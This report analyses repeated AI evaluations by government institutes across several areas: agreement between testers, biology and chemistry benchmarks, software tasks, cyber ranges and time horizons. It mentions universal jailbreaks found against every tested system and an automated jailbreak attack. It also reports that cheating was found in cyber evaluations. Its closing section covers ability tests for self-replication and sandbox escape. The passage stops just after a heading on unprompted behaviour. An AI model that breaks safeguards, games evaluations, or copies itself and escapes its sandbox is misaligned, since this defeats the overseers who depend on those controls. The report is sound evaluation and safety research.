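The clearest evidence on whether evaluators agree comes from a pilot in October and November 2024, in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot and is by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies from several countries. Only the US institute ran one of the three benchmarks, a test in fourteen languages, so the results can be compared on the other two.

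One test was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same examples. Their results still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams then shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and how long a response it allowed. If a limit cuts the model off before it states the right number, for example, the software marks it wrong. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% ± 0.5 for the US institute and 94.8% ± 0.6 for the UK institute.

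In the other test, SQuAD2.0, the model reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which have no answer in the text. This time the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high.

| Institute | Prompting | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
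| Singapore | Four examples, no step-by-step reasoning, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| UK | No examples, no step-by-step reasoning, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The gap between the US and UK scores is more than twenty times either score's margin of error, and it did not come from a bug. All three scores are valid, but they measure slightly different things because one team put more effort into drawing out what the model could do. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes recommended steps such as registering a test's design in advance, and found it useful to report the range of scores that different approaches produced.

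The maths result is encouraging because competent teams could find the cause of a disagreement once they shared their work. But they looked only because their results differed. If Singapore had tested the model alone, its 89.9% might have gone unquestioned. A single institute whose elicitation improves over the years could likewise miss the effect on its scores, unless someone also runs the old prompts on the new model. Both benchmarks were also easy, and the network thought models were probably already near the maximum scores. Harder tasks with more tools and steps would give evaluators more ways to differ.

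### Later exercises in the network

The network held a second exercise on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports 6,000 newly translated prompts, more than 130,000 prompts on cyber security and 40 agent tasks. These figures do not show how closely the testers agreed. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders of the exercise and does not list the United States among the participants.

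A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents on fraud, cyber security and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, again not including the United States. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Later that year the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI presented the change as a commitment to evidence-driven methods.

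In the third exercise, agents also had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the Singapore and South Korean institutes, followed this up with a joint evaluation of data leaks. One reason was that human and automated graders can judge the same behaviour inconsistently, because opinions differ about the task and its context. Sharing code would not settle such disagreements. For example, if an agent sends a customer's address to a colleague who may or may not need it, two careful people can reasonably disagree about whether that was a leak.

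### Joint work since December 2024

The o1 report appears to have been the last joint pre-deployment report by the US and UK institutes. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, which lists the institute's posts up to 26 October 2026, includes no later one. The UK institute has continued on its own to publish tests of leading American models, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The two institutes may have tested other unreleased models together without publishing the results.

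The two institutes published one more joint assessment in July 2026, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It came out a week after the model became available to use and shortly before its planned release for download. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier. In a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the path in one of ten attempts.

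The institutes presented these as shared results, without separate American and British scores. Readers get one clear answer but can't see whether each institute would have reached it independently. The written findings compare K3 with GLM-5.2 and recent American models, and include none of the reference models from 2024. Leaving those out was practical, because a model from 2024 would probably score very poorly on these tests, but it means no shared model links the 2026 assessment to the 2024 reports.

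Some cooperation has continued without producing scores. After the US institute became CAISI, OpenAI described voluntary work with both institutes that included joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse and security testing of its products. OpenAI said the work led to security improvements. Fixing a weakness probably helps the company's users more than publishing another score would, but without a score, outsiders have no result to compare with the next model's.

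## What have repeated UK tests shown in biology, chemistry, software and safeguards?

The joint reports of 2024 compared each new model with three or four others. On 18 December 2025, AISI published a much longer series in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Until then, the UK institute had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

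The series covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Over that period, the best models went from well below PhD-level experts to well above them on biology questions. They also went from failing almost every software task that takes a person an hour to completing about two in five. Some models' safeguards became much harder to break, but the institute eventually broke the safeguards of every system it tested. The same publication includes results on cyber security, self-replication and persuasion.

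### How the institute built the series

For most tests, the institute gave each model ten attempts at every task and reported the average success rate, as with Pass@1 in the joint reports.

Most of the charts then plot the best score so far against the models' release dates, so the line can never fall. Suppose five models, in order of release, score 30%, 45%, 38%, 41% and 50%. The line rises to 45% with the second model, stays there through the third and fourth, and rises to 50% with the fifth.

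The institute did not name the models or their developers. It wanted to illustrate broad trends and said it was not trying to compare particular models or companies. It also withheld details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists other aims, including informing policy and giving the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. That last aim is a reason to consider the numbers separately from how they are described.

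### Biology and chemistry

The question-and-answer tests are the easiest to follow over time, because each has a fixed human score. The institute used two privately developed sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. They cover general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of computational tools. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The institute's example of equivalent experience is four or more years in biosecurity policy, so a group of only laboratory scientists might have scored differently.

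In the institute's tests, models scored about 40% below the expert baseline in biology in 2022. A model first passed the biology baseline in early 2024 and the chemistry baseline in the third quarter of that year. By 2025, the best biology score was about 60% above the expert baseline.

The experts scored only 38%, so the best model's score, which was 60% higher, was about 61% of the available marks (1.6 × 38%), up from about 23% in 2022. The test therefore still had room to measure further progress.

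Models had less room to improve on a subset of questions about troubleshooting, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for advice. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first outperformed them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did so. The best biology scores were about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. If models keep improving, this test will soon stop distinguishing good models from better ones.

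A harder version added photographs, for example of bacterial colonies in a dish, and phrased the questions as a novice might. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three kinds of task AISI used. In the second quarter of 2025, a model beat the experts for the first time, on two of the three kinds.

To test planning as well as knowledge, the institute asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Two AI graders scored each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that it lacked at least one essential component. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then had some of these carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. Although it checked only a selection, this makes the results more convincing than AI grades alone.

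The published protocol chart covers just three tasks, in bacteriology, virology and chemistry, so one unusual task could shape a whole line on it.

In a related study, people without scientific training wrote protocols for a virology procedure, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. It could mean that about 20% succeeded with only the internet and 54% with the model, or that 2% and 9% did, which would matter much less in practice. The institute gave the ratio without the two success rates, so the public can't tell how large the difference was.

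The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The first finding is important because it concerns people doing physical work. The second is weaker evidence that the model caused the success, since determined people may both ask more questions and do better work.

Progress was more uneven when models had to use tools to complete a longer design task. The institute tested them on designing plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The best models reached 100% on an easy version of one step, retrieving known sequences from a database, and their scores on a harder version rose. But they still struggled to complete the whole design, so someone who followed only the easy version would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

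### Software

The institute sorted its software tasks by how long experts thought a person would need: 15 seconds to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and more than an hour. In late 2023, the most advanced models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks in the longest group. By mid-2025, the average success rate was 42%.

Sorting the tasks by time makes the result easier to interpret than a bare percentage, because most people have some idea of what an hour's work involves. The times are estimates, though, and the institute did not measure how long people took. The longest group also has no stated upper limit, so a model could do well on it by completing the tasks that take 70 minutes and failing those that take a day.

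These were also "well-scoped" tasks, with a clear goal. Much of a programmer's job is working out what the goal should be, so a score of 42% doesn't mean that a model could do 42% of the job. The rise from under 5% to 42% in less than two years is still strong evidence of change. It is too large to be explained by a few lucky attempts, although better software around the models may account for part of it.

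### How large a gap has to be

The web edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains how the institute calculated its margins of error. For most tests, it used the standard error of the mean (SEM), much as in the joint reports:

SEM = s / √n

Here n is the number of tasks, and s is the standard deviation of the model's success rates on them. s is high if the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, and low if it succeeds about half the time at every task.

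On a test with 40 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is about 6 percentage points (0.4 divided by the square root of 40). A model that scores 50% has a 95% range of roughly 38% to 62%, or about two standard errors either side. If its successor scores 55%, that is little evidence that the successor is better.

Running each task more often has limited benefit, because ten attempts at 40 tasks produce 400 results but still cover only 40 tasks. To halve the standard error, the institute would need about 160 tasks. With the same standard deviation, the 280 questions in each science test would give a standard error of about 2.4 points. The rise in biology, from about 23% to 61%, is many times larger.

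The formula overstates the uncertainty in comparisons between two models that take the same 40 tasks, because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores and part of the uncertainty cancels out. It is better to subtract one model's success rate from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error of the average difference. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, that standard error would be about 3 points. A gap of 10 points would then be fairly convincing, though it might look doubtful if judged by each model's separate margin of error. Outsiders would need the scores on each task to do this, but the institute published only averages.

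### Safeguards

The institute's specialists test safeguards against misuse by measuring how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with a wide range of harmful requests. The institute found one for every system it tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The most widely quoted result compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break the second's. The jailbreaks then worked on 98% and 89% of requests, respectively. The institute cautioned that a model's compliance does not show that its answer was accurate or that a novice could use it.

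The improved safeguards were an obstacle for casual users, and the institute expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours. But for an expert, seven hours is less than a working day.

The institute made several other comparisons of the same kind:

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
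| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 10 times as long |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (other misuse) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

These other comparisons make the 40-fold rise harder to interpret. Two recent models from different companies differed about tenfold, and results for a single model varied thirtyfold depending on the request. As with the choice of attack in the Sonnet tests, the choice of models could make safeguards appear to have improved or declined. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the rise as happening "between model generations", which suggests that one product line became safer. The institute itself referred only to "two leading systems" and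 did not say that one company made both.

The time needed to break a system also depends on the attacker. Another expert might have broken the second system in three hours or needed twenty, and two timings are too few to show how much the choice of attacker matters. The rise from minutes to hours is still probably real, because the institute linked it to specific layers of protection that several companies had added. But the biology questions give a much firmer trend than these two timings.

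The institute found almost no relationship between models' capability, measured by a standard science test, and how well they resisted attacks in a public competition (R² = 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance). It concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. This is encouraging because companies can choose to do better, but it also means that a newer model will not necessarily be safer.

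### What the presentation hides

A line showing the best score so far is a sensible way to track dangerous knowledge. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use the most capable model available, and when a weaker model is released later, the stronger one remains available.

An attacker looks for the weakest safeguards among models that are capable enough, so a record of the best-defended system is a poor guide to the risk. A series that tracked the least-defended frontier model each year would be more useful to the public. The institute evidently has some of the data, since it found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems.

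The institute gave a reasonable argument for still caring about the strongest defences. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls over time, so others will eventually have the same ability without the safeguards. Good defences on the leading models delay that point and give everyone else time to prepare. But the institute also estimated, from outside data on general ability, that open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones, so the delay is short if biology follows the same pattern.

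The best-so-far line also does not show when scores fall. In the five-model example, the third model scored seven points below the second, and the line stayed flat. A company could release a model worse than its predecessor, or several companies could stall for a year, and the chart would look the same. If a developer kept dangerous biology out of its training data and its model's score dropped as a result, other developers would have reason to do the same, but the chart would not show the drop.

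Chance can also push such a line upwards, because the line follows whichever of several equally good models had the luckiest run. Ten attempts per task should keep this effect small.

One company's model took about ten times as long to break as another's. The institute attributed the uneven state of safeguards largely to companies' effort and their decisions about which systems get the best protection. Because the companies are not named, customers and legislators cannot tell which made the better choices or act on the finding.

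For comparison, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten major developers and names some of them. The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of dangerous biology queries, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. The best open-weight model refused less than half. This test differs from the UK safeguard tests because refusing a request is easier than resisting a determined attacker, but it shows that a single trend line can cover models that vary widely.

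Because the models are anonymous, outsiders also can't check which ones the institute included. It did not publish a list of the 30 or more models, and a chart of the best result so far has no visible gap where a model is missing.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Announcing that a named system's safeguards can be broken in 30 minutes would help attackers choose a target until the developer fixed the weakness. Naming models could also discourage developers from giving voluntary access, although the institute did not offer this as a reason. Neither reason applies strongly to a two-year-old chemistry score. The institute had already named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in the joint reports, and it named later models in its cyber evaluations, so its agreements with developers evidently do not rule out naming in general.

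As a compromise, the institute could name models once they are no longer in wide use. Failing that, it could publish a list of the models without their scores and give each one the same code letter in every chart. Readers could then see regressions and gaps without learning which company's safeguards are currently weakest.

### Results from 2026

UK AISI hoped to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, and the UK government described it as "becoming a regular publication", but neither set a date for the next one. UK AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no second edition, so the public comparison with PhD-level experts stops at models released by October 2025.

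In 2026 the institute mostly studied new questions about safeguards, so its results do not extend the earlier series. In February it introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The seven hours of expert work recorded earlier are a meaningful barrier only while the attack needs an expert, so a future series would probably also have to record how much computing power the attack uses.

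Two studies in October examined specialised biological models, which work with proteins or other molecules, rather than the general-purpose models in the Trends Report. One tested whether developers of open-weight protein models can make them safer by removing certain data before training. The institute found that the filtering was effective and selective, but that further training could undo it. This fits the 2025 finding that open models are hard to protect because the developer loses control of them after release.

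The other October study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and Walker, 2026), tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to a dangerous tool may do little good when its developer also publishes a detailed description of it. Each agent had training data, some information about the tool, a fixed amount of time and computing power, and no internet access. The agents had to rebuild selected functions of two open tools for protein design and one closed tool for designing molecules.

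The test combines software skill and biological risk, which the Trends Report measured separately. The open tools may have been in the agents' training data, so the test may partly measure familiarity, like other tests built on public material. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence consistent with memorisation, which varied between agents. Results on the closed tool are a better guide to what agents can work out for themselves.

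The closest thing to a second trends report came in December 2026, but it covered a different subject, whether people can still monitor what AI agents do. In May, the institute had published an account of how this oversight was likely to erode unless someone intervened, and it then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Readers could therefore compare the results with a published prediction, which the 2025 biology and software charts lacked, as well as with the previous model.

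## What have repeated UK tests shown in cyber security?

The UK institute's longest and most detailed public series of results is on cyber security and runs from 2023 to December 2026. Over that time, the best models went from failing more than nine in ten tasks suited to a junior professional to breaking into a well-secured simulated company network without help. The institute had to keep building harder tests, so the record is made up of several shorter series.

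### Four levels of difficulty

Most of the numbers come from the institute's "narrow cyber tasks". In each task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to reach a hidden flag. The institute sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number of tasks at each level in a set of 70, which the institute took from its full suite of 96 so that it could compare new models with old ones.

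| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical skills but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years' experience in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years' experience | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with at least 10 years' experience | 8 |

In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, according to AISI. The best score was just over 10% in early 2024 and reached 50% in 2025. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

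The 50% and the 73% come from different set-ups. The institute capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes) on the apprentice tasks and at 50 million on the expert tasks. The expert level in the 70-task set also has so few tasks that consistently solving one more raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 points.

AISI reported that its staff also spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, and that the model's score on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly ten points. A gain of that size is small compared with the rise from 10% to 50%, but it could account for the whole gap between two successive models.

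### How a time horizon works

A time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. It can keep rising after a percentage score has come too close to 100 to be informative. The UK institute took the method from METR, a research non-profit that applies it to software tasks.

The method needs a time for every task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model then attempts all the tasks, and the institute fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. The curve slopes downwards, since models generally fail more often at longer tasks. In its usual form it is

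P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in minutes, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the model's results. A larger b means success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which P equals a chosen success rate. For 50%, this is 2^(a/b). For 80%, it is 2^((a − 1.39)/b), because 80% success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.

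A hypothetical model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.7 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes. That gap is as large as two doublings of progress, so anyone comparing horizons from different sources has to check which success rate each source uses.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in the institute's tests. This means that the model would probably succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the institute's own. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. The success rate is also an average, and results vary a lot between tasks. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

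The institute measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the best models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year.

### Why the estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7

The 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, according to AISI. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 8 and the second by more than 34.

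The drop from 8 months to 4.7 may not mean that progress sped up over the winter, because the institute also changed the period it measured. The chart behind the 8-month figure goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (these work through a problem step by step before answering). If horizons doubled every 10 months until late 2024 and every 4.7 months after that, the average doubling time from early 2023 to mid-2025 would be about 7.6 months. The institute could therefore have arrived at estimates close to both figures even if the pace had not changed over the winter.

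New models probably contributed as well, since strong ones such as Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 or soon afterwards. AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but two or three new models together could still have had a larger effect.

The tasks may have changed too. The institute used a 70-task subset for historical comparisons, which suggests that it had added tasks to the suite. For the 2025 chart it relied on experts' estimates of task length, but by May 2026 it had timed people on more than a third of the tasks. If the old estimates were all too short by the same proportion, correcting them would lengthen every model's horizon without changing the doubling time. The doubling time would change only if the proportional errors differed between long and short tasks.

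So the fit definitely changed, the set of models very probably changed, and the tasks may have changed. The different starting date alone could explain most of the revision. Neither publication makes the obvious check of fitting the old and new data over the same period.

The faster pace since late 2024 still looks real. AISI used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. METR has different tasks and testers, so the agreement with AISI's cyber results is reassuring, although AISI chose the same starting point for both calculations.

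### Two models above the trend

In April 2026 UK AISI tested two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that did much better than either the 8-month or the 4.7-month trend predicted. It said in May that it didn't know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 shows no later update to the doubling time, so there is still no public answer.

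The narrow tasks were by then too easy to settle it. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. When a model succeeds at everything, the results contain no sign of where its success rate starts to fall. Its horizon could be 15 hours or 150. The institute could calculate horizons for these models only because it kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens, which artificially lowered their scores. (At 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.)

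The UK test series helped with a public argument about Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating the danger. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests.

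The sceptics were right that Anthropic had no great lead over OpenAI, but both models stand out against three years of earlier results, which supports the claim that something unusual had happened. This is the best example so far of a series of tests showing something that a single release could not.

### "The Last Ones"

Each narrow task tests a particular skill, but a real attack combines many skills. To test whether models can combine them, the institute built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must complete a long sequence of steps. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step company network from the Kimi K3 assessment. It has about 20 machines, and the model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected database. The institute estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM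 Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, which testers use to score partial progress.

Public results on ranges were modest until 2026. In December 2025, AISI reported on the first three of nine flags in one range. Models increasingly found the easiest one but seldom the other two, even though AISI tested each flag separately. Four months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range "The Last Ones" from start to finish.

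The table gives the main results on "The Last Ones" that the institute published between April and July 2026, including the joint results on Kimi K3. A dash means the written results give no figure.

| Model | Published | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May | – | 6 of 10 |
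| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps is a little misleading. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged just under 18, not far beyond Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the two models' averages comes from those three complete runs. They are also what matters to someone defending a network, since an attacker who can try ten times needs to succeed only once.

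Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. On this range alone, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview might have been no better than the first. But the later checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower imitates a site with industrial equipment, and the first checkpoint had got stuck in the site's office systems.

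Together, the two results make it likely that the improvement was real. AISI concluded that an update to an existing model can matter as much as a new release. A series with one score per product name would not have shown this improvement.

The range is less useful for comparisons with older models. Testers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at most 10 million tokens per run, compared with 100 million for the newest models, and no model completed the range on a budget below 30 million. The published results therefore can't show how far the older models would have got under the later conditions.

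"The Last Ones" is also an easy target compared with real networks. It has no defenders or defensive software, models aren't penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm, and the builders included a route for the attacker to find. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had completed the range by July, the most reliable of them in 6 and 7 out of ten attempts.

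### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers lose control of open-weight models after release, so the time these models take to catch up with closed ones is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. The institute measures this lag by finding a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two release dates.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6 from February, and got about as far on "The Last Ones" as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

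DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the July results, fits this range less well. It matched a closed model five months older on the narrow tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier. Its lag there must therefore have been more than seven months. The headline figure describes the best open-weight model, and the institute treated the comparison on cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it had so few of them.

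Other results roughly agree with a lag of 4 to 7 months. Kimi K3's average on "The Last Ones" was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. K3 completed the test once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but its other nine attempts averaged about 15 steps, so three months understates its lag. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities, not only in cyber security, to be similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

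The difference in ability between closed and open-weight models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. If closed models start improving faster, the same lag will mean a bigger difference. The lag also describes only past progress: GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before the jump of April 2026, and the institute cautioned that this couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

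At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck, but they can make up for a low success rate.

### A harder range, solved at the first try

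After April 2026 the institute built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does valuable research. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and nobody planted a route through it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved it in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

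*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that the models solved it the first time it was used for testing. If horizons double every 4.7 months, models could handle tasks twice as long by the end of those five months. A test designed to be slightly too hard for today's models will probably be too easy by the time it is ready.

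A test that one model always fails and the next always passes also reveals little about the size of the improvement. The success rate can't show which of the two Astra models is better, but time and cost can. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve the range, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run. Measures like these could extend a series after success rates reach 100%, although prices also change for reasons unrelated to ability.

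The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because bigger budgets or better scaffolds might improve the results. That seems fair for what the models could do on this range but less so for real networks, because the range was easier than it should have been. No people were defending it, the testers had turned off some of Windows' protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended.

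Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, nevertheless thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the tests show the Astra models are "far more capable" than Mythos Preview. They may well be, but the published runs on Zero Energy included only OpenAI's models, and the comparison relies on Mythos Preview's results on a different, easier network. Running Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would have connected the April results to the December ones.

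Conditions had changed in other ways too. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident it reported in August and resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations by July, so some earlier successes may not reflect the skill the testers wanted to measure.

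Irregular, a private company that tests models, has published some results that fall between "never" and "always". Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one test rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, a large increase that still leaves room to measure further improvement. On another test, which uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level. Hard tests still existed at the end of 2026, but the UK institute's range could no longer separate the best models by whether they succeeded.

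## What have the tests shown about models acting beyond their instructions?

The UK institute has studied whether models could escape human control, and whether they go beyond their instructions when nobody has prompted them to. This is separate from testing whether a model can break into a simulated company network when asked, since a model that does so is following instructions. The institute's public results on what models are able to do go back to models from early 2023, but nearly all the published rates of unprompted behaviour date from July 2026 or later.

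Ability and behaviour need different tests. To measure ability, testers give the model a task and help it do its best, and even one success shows that it can do the task. Tests of behaviour must give the model an opportunity to misbehave without suggesting that it should. The result depends heavily on which opportunity the model is given, and a hundred runs without misbehaviour don't rule it out in the next hundred.

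### Could a model evade control?

The longest series is on self-replication, in which a model sets up working copies of itself on other computers. The institute's benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 tests of separate skills, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

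That figure is an average across separate tasks, but a real attempt would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The best models' scores were also uneven, which lowers the odds further. They did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. The tests also use simplified versions of the real tasks.

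UK AISI defines self-replication as a model copying itself without an explicit prompt. In RepliBench, testers set the task, so the results measure only whether models are able to do it. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. Its list of posts up to October 2026 includes no later RepliBench results. In March 2026, however, it introduced another ability test, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment).

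### Looking for behaviour that nobody prompted

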